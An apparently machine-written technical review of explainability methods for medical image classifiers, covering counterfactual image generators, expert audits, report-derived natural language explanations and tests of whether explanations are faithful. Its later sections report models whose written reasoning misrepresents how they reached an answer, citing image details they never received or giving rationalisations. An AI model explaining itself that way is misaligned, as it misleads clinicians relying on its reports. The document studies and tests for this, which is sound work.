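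However, the trim appeared mainly in a factor that also controlled the scan's rotation, and this factor contributed little. The two most important factors controlled how sharp the outer layer looked and how the retina curved. Klein and colleagues conclude that a developer who saw only the heat map would have reported a shortcut that the model didn't use.

That conclusion is too strong. The heat map covers the whole path from pixels to prediction, so if it is accurate about the edges, they must affect the prediction through some factor. The trim also appeared in a second factor, and a scan with a large trim disturbed several factors, so the trim could influence the diagnosis through the factor named "curvature". Painting over the trim and checking whether the prediction changes would be a better test.

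The second dataset contained skin lesions. The model classified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the heat map was spread almost evenly over the image. In the factor-based explanation, skin brightness and mole size contributed most to the mistake. This explanation is more useful than the heat map, but Klein and colleagues leave an expert to decide whether either factor is a shortcut, and they describe no review by dermatologists.

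Explaining diagnoses this way also lowers accuracy substantially. With labels for about 2% of the retinal scans, balanced accuracy was 59.7% at β = 1 and 54.8% at β = 4, where guessing gives 25%. When the team let the same encoder continue to learn from the labels, accuracy rose to 82.8%. Using more than ten factors also raised accuracy but cluttered the explanations. A hospital would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy for a clearer explanation.

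*Feature-reconstructed diabetic retinopathy classification using variational autoencoder with disentanglement factor* (2026) applies a β-VAE to photographs of the retina. It presents the reconstructed images as explanations because they emphasise signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). This claim needs checking, since a β-VAE tends to lose small details first. A reconstruction also shows what information the code retains, but the classifier may not use all of it.

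### Putting redrawn images before experts

Researchers can keep an existing classifier's accuracy by training a separate generator to explain it. Three studies did this and asked specialists to interpret the results.

#### Eyes and chest X-rays

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) studied eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. It used StylEx, a method from *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021). StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Many of StyleGAN2's internal coordinates each control a single visible attribute, although the training does not require this.

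StylEx adds an encoder so that the generator can redraw a real image. It also adds two terms to the loss, one to keep the redrawn image similar to the original and one to keep the classifier's output the same. Neither term separates the factors. The researchers relied on the separation that StyleGAN2 already had and chose the relevant factors afterwards.

They started with 5,952 coordinates and discarded 2,048 that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, and counted how often the classifier's probability moved by more than 0.15. A coordinate usually passed if this happened in about 10% of the images of both classes, or 20% of one class, and if the direction of the change was consistent. Across the eight tasks, 42 attributes passed.

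One specialist in each field then chose 15 of the 42 for discussion, preferring attributes that were clear, distinct and physiologically plausible. These filters are practical but could hide shortcuts. An attribute that affects 3% of patients would fail the 10% threshold, and an implausible attribute may be what an auditor needs to see. *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging* carries a similar risk. It obtains 512 candidate factors for images from a swallowed camera and keeps those that concern disease. Because it sets aside those for anatomy or blur, a classifier that relied on blur would look better than it is.

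The panel for chest X-rays had one radiologist and the panel for eyes had two ophthalmologists, alongside machine-learning engineers, epidemiologists and other researchers. The panels saw five animated examples of each attribute, together with the change in the prediction. The clinicians described what changed, and each panel as a whole discussed why it might matter.

| Prediction | Change in the image | Effect on the predicted probability | The panel's interpretation |
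|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes reach further into the lens | Rises | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Left side of the heart is larger | Rises | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Image is darker | Rises | Perhaps portable X-rays, often taken of sicker patients |
| Low haemoglobin | Eyeliner is thicker | Rises | Makeup and low haemoglobin are both more common in women |
| Poor blood sugar control | Pale ring around the cornea is thicker | Falls | The sickest patients had left the screening programme |
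| Poor blood sugar control | Edge of the eyelid is paler | Rises | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |

The known signs are a useful control because they show that the method can recover what clinicians already look for. The eyeliner result has extra support because the same classifier also predicted the patient's sex, and thicker eyeliner made it more likely to predict that the patient was female.

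Other interpretations are more like reasonable guesses. In a classifier trained to predict whether a patient was Black, higher collarbones lowered the prediction. The panel associated high collarbones with X-rays taken at the bedside, from front to back. They expected these to be more common among Black patients, which would have raised the prediction instead. But in this dataset, front-to-back images made up 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of white patients, which fits the result. An expert can often think of a reason for an effect in either direction, so interpretations need to be checked against the data in this way.

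The experts couldn't explain some of the attributes. Lang and colleagues recommend the method for studying models and datasets, but say it may not reliably explain an individual patient's result.

#### Skin cancer

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin cancer classifiers, including two from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). A journal version appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). For each classifier, the team trained one generator on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin) and another on ordinary photographs. Each generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same lesion.

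The generators weren't trained to separate factors, and the two versions could differ in several ways. Two dermatologists separated the factors afterwards by listing the differences they saw. They worked independently on shuffled pairs, without knowing which version was which or which classifier it came from. This is stricter than an open panel discussion because the reviewers couldn't fit their descriptions to the prediction.

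A pair was eligible only if the classifier put the two images on opposite sides of the decision threshold and both dermatologists judged them free of visual artefacts. For each classifier, the final set used 100 dermatoscope images and 92 photographs, making 960 pairs in total.

The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion more often than any other difference. Darker pigment usually made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm, a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, which treated darker pigment in dermatoscope images as a sign of a benign lesion. The classifiers also responded to hair, brown spots and pinkness in the surrounding skin, sometimes in opposite directions.

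DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of pinkness without a generator. They used ordinary software to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and recorded how the predictions changed. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's predictions (DeepDerm) towards benign and another's (Scanoma) towards malignant. Both results matched the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

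This is very good evidence that colour affects these classifiers. Most of the other attributes have no such support, because no reliable tool could change them one at a time. For example, darker surrounding skin went with a malignant prediction, but the generator may have mixed skin tone with lighting. How often the dermatologists noted a difference also doesn't measure its influence, since they may have missed a subtle change with a large effect.

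#### Embryos

Rotem, Gilboa and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that separates high-quality from low-quality embryos for in vitro fertilisation. Their dataset contained 11,211 time-lapse videos from three fertility centres. According to Ben-Gurion University, where the method originated, the researchers worked with AIVF, a fertility start-up.

*DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images* (Rotem and Zaritsky, 2024) describes a method that disentangles the factors by training with a six-term loss. Some terms make the redrawn images realistic and keep the classifier's output unchanged. Others reduce the correlation between factors and tie some of the factors to the classifier's output. DISCOVER ranks factors by their correlation with this output, then redraws images with one factor moved by three standard deviations. On photographs of cats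 and dogs, where anyone can judge the answer, the top three factors were the size of the nose, muzzle and face.

Embryologists linked the top two embryo factors to the embryo's size and the quality of its outer cell layer, both of which relate to standard grading. They interpreted the third as the texture of the fluid-filled cavity, which looked denser and more granular in high-quality embryos. Standard grading doesn't include this texture, so it could be a new sign of quality or merely a feature that accompanies one.

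Removing the correlation between factors does not guarantee that they are fully separated. Suppose one factor takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a second factor is its square. Their correlation is zero, but the first determines the second. Experts therefore need to check that a redrawn embryo differs from the original in only one respect.

### Newer generators

Several recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual, the software typically adds noise to a scan and then removes it in small steps, steering each step towards the class the classifier should predict. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) uses diffusion models for retinal images and aims for minimal, realistic and meaningful changes. *MedDiME* (2026) works on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. Guiding an image towards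 a class doesn't by itself separate the changes, so an expert may again have to untangle several that appear together.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) again uses disentangled factors and a StyleGAN. It separates the factors that two groups of images share from those that distinguish them, and swaps only the distinguishing factors. An edit takes 0.25 seconds. However, the method doesn't use a classifier. Its images can show how diseased and healthy scans differ in a dataset, but a particular classifier may use only some of those differences.

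*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) instead derives the changes from the classifier alone. It does not test whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing a model, leaving that to future work.

### From a changed output to a sign the model uses

Suppose increasing a factor raises a chest X-ray classifier's confidence in heart failure, and a radiologist says the heart has grown. The inference that the classifier uses heart size can still fail in three ways.

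#### Two changes at once

A factor that changes how the heart looks may also darken the X-ray slightly. The radiologist notices the heart, but the classifier may be responding to the exposure. This is most likely when two attributes occur together in patients, because training then favours factors that combine them, as Träuble and colleagues showed.

To check whether heart size or exposure changed the prediction, a developer can measure both in the redrawn images, then change one without the generator. For example, if the factor raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.70, and darkening the original X-ray by the same amount raises it to 0.68, exposure explains nearly all of the effect. DeGrave and colleagues' colour test works this way. Software can't easily enlarge a heart without changing anything else, but a developer can compare real X-rays with different heart sizes and matching exposure.

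#### Unrealistic images

A classifier's response to an image unlike any real scan is weak evidence of how it classifies real patients' scans. Changing a factor by a large amount is more likely to produce such an image. Lang and colleagues used a step of four standard deviations in their search. If a factor follows a normal distribution, only about one image in 16,000 lies that far or farther from the average.

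Radiologists can check whether generated images look real. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, five radiologists tried to tell 55 generated X-rays from 48 real ones, and also diagnosed images of both kinds. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026), students and doctors compare a real X-ray with an altered one of the same patient, a design that suits counterfactuals better.

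Passing such a test isn't enough. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026) reports that radiologists detected few of the synthetic X-rays when they viewed images one at a time. A classifier may respond to traces of the generator that people can't see, so a developer should first redraw the image without changing any factor. If this moves the probability from 0.40 to 0.55, a factor that moves it by another 0.15 isn't convincing. The developer should then repeat the test with smaller changes to the factor, because a sign that matters in patients should affect the probability even when it varies only as much as it does in patients.

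#### A missing feature

DISCOVER found no factor for the inner cell mass, the cluster of cells that becomes the fetus, although embryologists had used it to grade the training images. Rotem and colleagues suggest that other properties together contained the same information. Alternatively, the classifier may use the inner cell mass directly, but the factors failed to capture this. To find out, researchers could compare embryos that match on the known factors but have different inner cell mass grades. If the classifier's score still varies with the grade, the factors don't fully explain the score.

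Small shortcuts are easy to miss too. When Klein and colleagues tried their method on Covid-19 X-rays, the factors didn't capture the tokens in the images, which earlier classifiers had used as a shortcut. Their model can only use its ten factors, but a token could slightly alter a factor without appearing in the blurry redrawn image. The prediction would then depend on something no expert could see in that image. Erasing the token from the original X-ray and running the model again would reveal this.

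That check works only for a shortcut somebody already suspects. Developers can estimate how many others a method might miss by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a small mark to the diseased training images, train a classifier, and confirm that erasing the mark changes its predictions. If the redrawn images never show the mark, the method could easily miss a real shortcut of the same size.

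## Training a network to write its own explanation

An expert has to put the change in a counterfactual image into words, whereas a self-explaining network writes a natural language explanation along with its prediction. This explanation is a sentence that justifies that one prediction, such as "the opacity at the left base is worrisome for pneumonia". In medicine, most of the sentences the network learns from come from reports that radiologists wrote for other purposes.

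### From birds to X-rays

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) developed the approach in *Generating Visual Explanations*, using photographs of 200 bird species. They distinguish introspective explanations, which describe how the network reached its output (for instance, that a certain filter was highly active), from justifications, which describe visible evidence that fits the output (for instance, that the bird has red eyes). They chose justification because it suits people who don't know how networks work, but a justification can be plausible without being faithful to how the network reached its output.

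The explanation also has to justify the label, which a caption doesn't need to do. "A large bird with a white neck" is true of a western grebe, but it could also describe an albatross. Mentioning the grebe's red eye helps to explain the label because the eye is visible in the picture and distinguishes the species.

The system first runs a bird classifier. It then passes the image features and the predicted species to an LSTM, a type of network that writes one word at a time. Training minimises

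L = L_words − λ · E[p(C | s)]

L_words is low when the LSTM gives a high probability to the words people used to describe that picture. For the second term, the LSTM writes a sentence s, and a text classifier, given only s, estimates the probability that it describes the correct species C. Suppose the classifier gives the bronzed cowbird a probability of 0.1 for "a black bird" and 0.6 for "a black bird with a red eye". The second sentence gets a larger reward, so training makes the LSTM more likely to write it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs.

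Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full version had an average rank of 2.78 and the plain captioning version 3.11. Random ranking would average 3, so the advantage was small. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the LSTM the wrong species, labelling a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, its explanation mentioned colours that weren't in the picture. A medical network could likewise describe features that aren't in the image when it explains a wrong diagnosis.

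*MDNet* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) applied similar methods to microscope images of bladder tissue. Pathologists' reports on these images describe several features, such as the size and density of cell nuclei, and end with a conclusion. A single LSTM writes all the descriptions, and a start signal sets which feature it describes. For each word, the system shows an attention map marking the parts of the image that the LSTM weighted most.

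In *TieNet*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018) trained an image network and an LSTM together on chest X-rays and their reports. For a new X-ray, TieNet writes a preliminary report, then classifies the diseases from the image features and its internal representation of that text. On X-rays from Indiana University, its AUC was on average 6% higher than that of the best earlier system.

#### An early test with clinicians

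In *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*, Spinks and Moens (2019) tied the diagnosis and the explanation more closely together. Their system converts an X-ray into 400 numbers, and a decoder turns 300 of them into a sentence. The first word is the diagnosis and the rest is the justification, as in "cardiomegaly: heart size slightly elevated". The system also generates a similar X-ray with the nearest alternative diagnosis.

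Three clinicians judged this system and a separate network that explained its diagnoses with saliency maps. They looked at 150 X-rays for each.

| Question | Saliency maps | Text and alternative X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence help explain the diagnosis? (1–4) | 1.31 | 2.39 |
| Does the network seem to know which parts of the X-ray matter? (1–4) | 1.81 | 2.45 |
| Do you agree with the diagnosis? (0–1) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
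| How certain are you of your own diagnosis? (1–4) | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The clinicians clearly preferred the new explanations, but it's unclear from the study whether the sentence or the extra X-ray made the difference. The new explanations also didn't make them more certain of their own diagnoses. The task was very easy to explain in words, because the only possible labels were "normal" and "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). A sentence about heart size therefore does little more than repeat the diagnosis.

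### Reports and explanations

Most medical systems that write text produce reports. *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation* (Messina, Pino and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 40 papers on generating them. In most of them, the goal was text as similar as possible to a radiologist's. A typical report has a findings section, which lists normal and abnormal observations, and an impression section, which draws the conclusion. It may also rely on the patient's history or an earlier scan.

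Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia from an X-ray whose report reads "Heart size is normal. There is an opacity at the left base. No pneumothorax." The report mentions the opacity but doesn't connect it with pneumonia, and the other two sentences are irrelevant to the prediction. An explanation has to pick out the opacity and state the connection. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* that earlier attempts to add text to medical classifiers mostly gave details such as a disease's location, using templates or sentences from similar images.

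### Order, modules and training

In most systems, the classifier predicts first and a language model then explains the prediction. This makes it easy to write one sentence for each disease, but the sentence comes too late to affect the diagnosis. The alternative is to explain first and predict from the explanation. If the classifier received only the text, the diagnosis would have to depend on it, but the classifier would miss any finding the text left out. TieNet compromises by classifying from both its text representation and the image features, so it can reach a diagnosis that its text doesn't support.

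*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) also distinguishes modular systems, which have separate parts for predicting and explaining, from unified ones, in which one model does both. In a modular system, a developer can inspect what the classifier passes to the language model. A unified system generates both the diagnosis and the explanation as text, and nothing in its design requires them to depend on the same evidence.

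A modular system can freeze the classifier or train both parts together. Freezing is the only option for explaining a finished product, because further training would change it. But suitable training sentences are hard to find. If the classifier wrongly predicts pneumonia, no radiologist has written a sentence explaining why that X-ray shows pneumonia. Each classifier also makes different mistakes.

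With joint training, the sentences also shape the image network. MDNet updates its image network with a mixture of two gradients:

g = (1 − β) · g_diagnosis + β · η · g_sentences

β sets how much the sentences count, and η enlarges their gradient, which is often smaller than the gradient from the diagnosis. At β = 0, the image network would learn from the diagnosis alone.

### MIMIC-NLE: explanations taken from reports

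Kayser and colleagues built MIMIC-NLE, the first large set of natural language explanations for medical images. Paying radiologists to write tens of thousands of explanations would be very expensive, so the team looked for existing ones in the 227,827 reports of MIMIC-CXR, a public chest X-ray collection.

1. Take every sentence from the findings and impression sections, which gives 1,383,533 sentences.
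2. Remove sentences with anonymised data, and those about the patient's history, recommendations or the scanning technique. This leaves 1,007,002.
3. Use CheXbert, a program that labels report text, to find which of 14 findings each sentence mentions and whether it calls them present, absent or uncertain. Also look for phrases that often signal an explanation, such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for".
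4. Keep the sentences that fit one of 12 rules, which leaves 43,612.
5. Remove duplicates and studies without a frontal X-ray, which leaves 38,003.

The rules in step 4 are needed because CheXbert can detect two findings in a sentence but can't determine which one explains the other. Consolidation is clearly evidence for pneumonia, but the relationship between atelectasis and consolidation is ambiguous, because a radiologist may mention consolidation as a sign of atelectasis or may mean that a shadow could be either.

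The team worked with an outside radiologist to draw an evidence graph, whose arrows run from a finding to the diagnoses it can reliably support. They also inspected all 121 combinations of labels that appeared at least 25 times in explanatory sentences. For common pairs, such as lung opacity and pneumonia, the rules accept any sentence that mentions both. For rarer pairs, such as a widened central chest and oedema (fluid in the lungs), the sentence must also contain one of the signal phrases.

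One of the researchers checked 100 of the extracted sentences and judged that 92 used the evidence correctly to explain the diagnosis. But a sentence can satisfy the extraction rules without giving much of a reason. Rio-Torto and colleagues quote "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema", which doesn't identify the findings. About 15% of the sentences contain no evidence that CheXbert detects, though some of these give a reason that its 14 labels don't cover.

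#### Training on the sentences

The classifier assigns each of ten conditions to one of three levels: negative, uncertain or positive. For each diagnosis that it considers uncertain or positive, a language model receives the image representation r, the full set of predictions Y and the name of the diagnosis d, and writes a sentence. In outline, training minimises

L = L_class − Σ_t log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1), r, Y, d)

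The first term of the loss function penalises wrong diagnoses. The second penalises the language model for giving a low probability to each word w_t that the radiologist used. If the radiologist wrote "opacity" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30.

The second term also trains the classifier's image network. Kayser and colleagues argue that this forces the network to learn representations that contain the correct reasoning for each diagnosis. The term does push the representation to contain the evidence, but the classifier doesn't have to use it. For example, the same representation could contain both the opacity, which the language model mentions, and the hospital's metal token, which determines the prediction.

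During training, the language model receives the correct diagnosis instead of the predicted one, so it only explains correct diagnoses. Kayser and colleagues also score explanations only when the diagnosis is correct. Neither the training nor the scores cover wrong diagnoses, which is when a doctor would most need to notice weak evidence.

#### Three models and one clinician

The team compared three language models, each joined to DenseNet-121, the design that CheXNet uses. The first, RATCHET, is a transformer originally built to write X-ray reports. The second is a version of TieNet adapted to explain the labels instead of predicting them from its text. The third, DPT, uses GPT-2.

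A clinician looked at 50 X-rays, each with a diagnosis and four sentences in random order. One sentence was the radiologist's and the others came from the three models. The clinician rated how well each sentence explained the diagnosis, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

| Source | Clinician's rating | Rated at least as high as the radiologist's | CLEV | BERTScore | METEOR | CIDEr | Classifier's AUC |
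|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 3.20 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| RATCHET | 2.90 | 48% | 74.7 | 77.6 | 14.1 | 37.9 | 0.664 |
| TieNet | 2.60 | 40% | 78.0 | 78.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 0.646 |
| DPT | 2.66 | 48% | 74.9 | 77.3 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 0.625 |

RATCHET came within 0.30 of the radiologists, partly because the radiologists' own sentences scored only 3.20. Kayser and colleagues say this rating was low because the clinician often disagreed with the report's author and lacked information about the patient, and because some sentences referred to changes since an earlier X-ray. With one clinician and 50 X-rays, the differences between the models are also quite uncertain.

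The classifiers were weak. DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.652 without explanations, and joint training raised it slightly with RATCHET but lowered it with the other two. Rio-Torto and colleagues report a larger gain with WeNLEX, from 0.651 to 0.673. Explaining needn't reduce accuracy, but it would be safer not to expect it to help.

### Why the automatic scores mislead

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. Kayser and colleagues designed one called CLEV ("clinical evidence"), which measures how often CheXbert finds exactly the same evidence in the generated sentence and the radiologist's.

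"Lung opacity" is the only evidence label in 29,115 of the 38,003 sentences, or 77%. If the test sentences have the same mix, a program that printed "there is an opacity" for every X-ray would have a CLEV score of about 77, higher than RATCHET and DPT and one point below TieNet. Kayser and colleagues suggest that TieNet, which the clinician rated lowest, led on this measure because it wrote generic sentences about opacities.

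Rio-Torto and colleagues reduce the problem of the common label by scoring each kind of evidence separately and averaging the scores. With four kinds of evidence, a program that always printed "opacity" would then score at most 25 out of 100. Even with this change, CLEV ignores where a finding is, how large it is and what it looks like.

Other scores compare the words directly. BLEU-4 measures how many runs of one to four words in the generated sentence also appear in the radiologist's. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, CIDEr gives more weight to rare phrases, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words.

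Suppose the radiologist wrote "Left basilar opacity is concerning for pneumonia", and consider two generated sentences:

- "Right basilar opacity is concerning for pneumonia" shares six of its seven words and has a BLEU-4 of about 81 out of 100, but it names the wrong lung.
- "Airspace disease at the left base suggests infection" has nearly the same meaning as the original but shares only the word "left". Its BLEU-4 is 0.

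RATCHET's BLEU-4 was 4.7, which could reflect bad explanations or merely different wording.

The results for the three models fit this. DPT's CIDEr score was about half of TieNet's, but the clinician rated DPT slightly higher. TieNet also had the highest BERTScore. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the bird study had a similar mismatch, with one of its five versions coming second on CIDEr and last in the bird watchers' judgments. Messina and colleagues also conclude that word-based scores don't accurately measure whether a generated report is medically correct.

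A network may also score well on such measures by copying sentences from its training data. In their 2021 review, Salahuddin and colleagues list repeating training sentences as a limitation of networks that write justifications. A copied sentence is fluent and uses the right vocabulary, even if it was written about another patient.

### Adding medical knowledge

GPT-2 learned from general text, which may be why DPT did poorly on X-rays. *LLaVA Needs More Knowledge* (Hamza, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix this with a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two terms and the relation between them. Its main system, KG-LLaVA, combines the graph with LLaVA, a general vision-language model, and works in four steps.

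1. A program called RadGraph extracts facts from the training reports. The team keeps those with the relation "suggestive of", such as "opacity suggestive of pneumonia".
2. MedCLIP converts each fact into a list of numbers.
3. For a new X-ray, MedCLIP converts the image in the same way, and the software retrieves the facts with the highest cosine similarity to it.
4. LLaVA receives the image, the predicted diagnoses and the retrieved facts, and writes the explanation.

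Retrieving short facts instead of whole reports also reduces the risk of revealing details about another patient.

On the MIMIC-NLE test set, KG-LLaVA had a CIDEr of 62.2 and an AUC of 0.830, compared with 37.9 and 0.664 for RATCHET. When Hamza and colleagues removed the step that retrieves information from the graph, CIDEr was still 60.1, so LLaVA and its training account for about nine tenths of the gain in CIDEr over RATCHET.

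The graph made a much bigger difference to Med-XPT, a smaller system they built with GPT-2.

| System and measure | No retrieval | Whole explanations retrieved | Facts retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-LLaVA, CIDEr | 60.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| KG-LLaVA, METEOR | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| Med-XPT, CIDEr | 17.4 | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| Med-XPT, METEOR | 7.8 | 13.5 | 11.0 |

Med-XPT scores higher on CIDEr when it retrieves facts and higher on METEOR when it retrieves whole explanations, so it isn't clear which kind of retrieval works better. The version that retrieves facts has the highest CIDEr score in the table, but it focused on the wrong finding in the one example that Hamza and colleagues discuss. The comparison with RATCHET isn't quite fair because the scores cover only correctly diagnosed cases, so a system with a better classifier is scored on a different set of sentences. Hamza and colleagues say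 that their system needs further clinical validation before hospitals use it.

Retrieval also adds a way for an explanation to misrepresent the model. MedCLIP selects the facts by comparing them with the image, regardless of what the classifier used. If the classifier predicts pneumonia from a metal token, MedCLIP may still retrieve "opacity suggestive of pneumonia", and LLaVA can turn that into a convincing sentence.

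More recent systems use knowledge graphs in other ways. *PathKGen* (2026) explains microscope images with a small graph of 177 terms and 317 relations, taken from a standard medical vocabulary and checked by pathologists. It reports that outside knowledge lets smaller models approach the performance of much larger ones, though its measures still include three word-overlap scores, including BLEU and METEOR. *CliQ-RRG* (2026) predicts disease labels and writes an intermediate report from the X-ray, then uses both to retrieve connected facts. A language model rewrites the result as questions and answers with a short summary. This format may be easier to read, but the rewriting can introduce further errors.

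### Models that reason before they answer

The latest vision-language models write out their reasoning before giving a diagnosis. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) cites two medical examples, MedVLM-R1 and MedVLThinker. MedVLM-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which Hendricks and colleagues had used to train a network to explain its bird classifications.

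 The same paper lists MedVLThinker as a set of simple baselines for medical reasoning with images and text.

Reinforcement learning removes the need for human-written explanations, because it can work with questions that have known answers. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at one question, each with some reasoning and an answer. Software gives attempt i a reward r_i, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the other attempts:

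A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes every word of an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the model makes four attempts. Two answer "pneumonia" and two answer "normal", so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the values of A are 1, 1, −1 and −1. One correct attempt mentions a real opacity at the left base, and the other mentions a pleural effusion that isn't there. Both get the same value of A, so training reinforces the false reasoning as strongly as the true reasoning. Over many questions, training should make false reasoning less common if it leads to more wrong answers, but it has no such effect on reasoning that doesn't affect the answer.

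One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well. *Lung-R1* (2026) does this for a language model that diagnoses lung disease. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, extracted medical relations from sources such as clinical guidelines and examination materials, and an annotation team reviewed the resulting graph. The graph supplies training examples and helps to set the reward, which should discourage medically unsound arguments. But "opacity suggests pneumonia" is sound whether or not the patient's X-ray shows an opacity, so a model that reads images would also need a reward for describing the image correctly.

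The reasoning can influence the diagnosis only if the model writes it first. Even then, the model still has the image when it chooses its answer, so P(a | x, s), the probability of an answer a given the image x and the reasoning s, may hardly change when s does.

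## How to test whether a written explanation is true of the model

A network trained on radiologists' sentences learns to write what a radiologist would write about an image. Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that such explanations reflect the people who wrote the training text and not the classifier, because this kind of training assumes that the classifier reasons as those people do. The assumption fails when the classifier is wrong. If it predicts pneumonia for a healthy patient because of a metal token in the image, a text generator that imitates radiologists will probably write about an opacity.

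*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees as they reasoned aloud about chest X-rays and traced the areas they were looking at. Models trained on the 103,592 recordings did better on several measures, including accuracy and visual faithfulness. But a model that imitates this reasoning can still give a radiologist's reasons for a diagnosis it reached in another way.

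Joint training only partly solves the problem, because the classifier and the text generator can use different parts of the image features they share. Suppose an X-ray has an opacity value of 3 and a token value of 2, and the pneumonia score is 0.1 × opacity + 2 × token. The opacity adds 0.3 to the score and the token adds 4. The generator can still use the opacity value to write an accurate sentence about the opacity, and neither part of the training loss penalises the mismatch. Researchers therefore have to test whether the text and the prediction depend on the same evidence.

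### Hide what the text mentions

If an explanation cites an opacity at the left base, a tester can cover that area and run the classifier again. If the explanation is true, the prediction should change. The test needs a control, because covering any part of an image can disturb a classifier. If covering the cited area changes 60 of 100 predictions and covering an equal area elsewhere changes 55, the cited area explains very little.

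Lotfinia and colleagues used controls of this kind in their audit of chest X-ray models. They hid either the region a radiologist had marked or a region of equal size elsewhere, and they replaced X-rays with others that had either the same label or the opposite one. One model, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label and 13.6% when it had the same label, so the changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. Without the same-label control, the 15.0% could have been mistaken for weak use of the image.

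A cruder test is to leave out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without attaching them. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The team also trained a small language model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without any images. It scored higher on the benchmark's test questions than the leading multimodal models and the radiologists, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A match with a reference text therefore can't establish that an explanation depends on the image.

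*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with 175 questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 37.7% correctly from the text alone, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The researchers also found explanations that justified correct answers by citing features of images the models had never received.

The same test works on written cases. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had them quote the passage behind each step of their reasoning. Blanking out one quoted passage at a time changed the answer in only about 10% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign that many of the steps were rationalisations.

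It's weaker evidence than it seems, because a case description often contains several clues to the same answer. A doctor who relied on fever, cough and a positive culture would keep the diagnosis after losing any one of them. Blanking out all the cited passages together would be a stricter test. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing a passage helped more often than it harmed, but the two rates are averaged over very different numbers of questions. For ChatGPT, which answered 92 questions correctly, the rate of harm is averaged over those 92 and the rate of help over only 8. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

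### Guess the prediction from the text

A faithful explanation should help a reader work out what the model predicted, a property called simulatability. To measure it, a tester hides the prediction, shows the reader the image with and without the explanation, and counts how often the reader guesses the prediction correctly in each case.

The weakness of asking readers to guess the model's diagnosis from its explanation is that the text can give the answer away. "Findings consistent with pneumonia" lets anyone guess "pneumonia" but gives no reason for the diagnosis. Asking readers to predict what the model will do with an altered image would be more informative. If the text cites an opacity, readers should expect the model's probability of pneumonia to fall when the opacity is erased, and the tester can check whether it does.

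### WeNLEX: turning the explanation back into an image

Rio-Torto and colleagues designed WeNLEX to train without a human-written explanation for every image. During training, it turns each explanation back into an image and checks how the classifier responds to that image.

1. The classifier, a DenseNet-121, extracts features from an X-ray x and predicts the diagnoses.
2. For each predicted diagnosis d, an encoder produces a list of 768 numbers, e_d, that represents a sentence.
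3. An image generator G turns these numbers into a 224 × 224 image.
4. The classifier processes the generated image, and the training loss compares the result with the original features and prediction.

A decoder turns the 768 numbers into words only when the system is in use. Training combines three losses. The feature loss is the distance between the classifier's features h for the original X-ray and their average over the K generated images:

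L_features = ‖h(x) − (1/K) Σ_d h(G(e_d))‖

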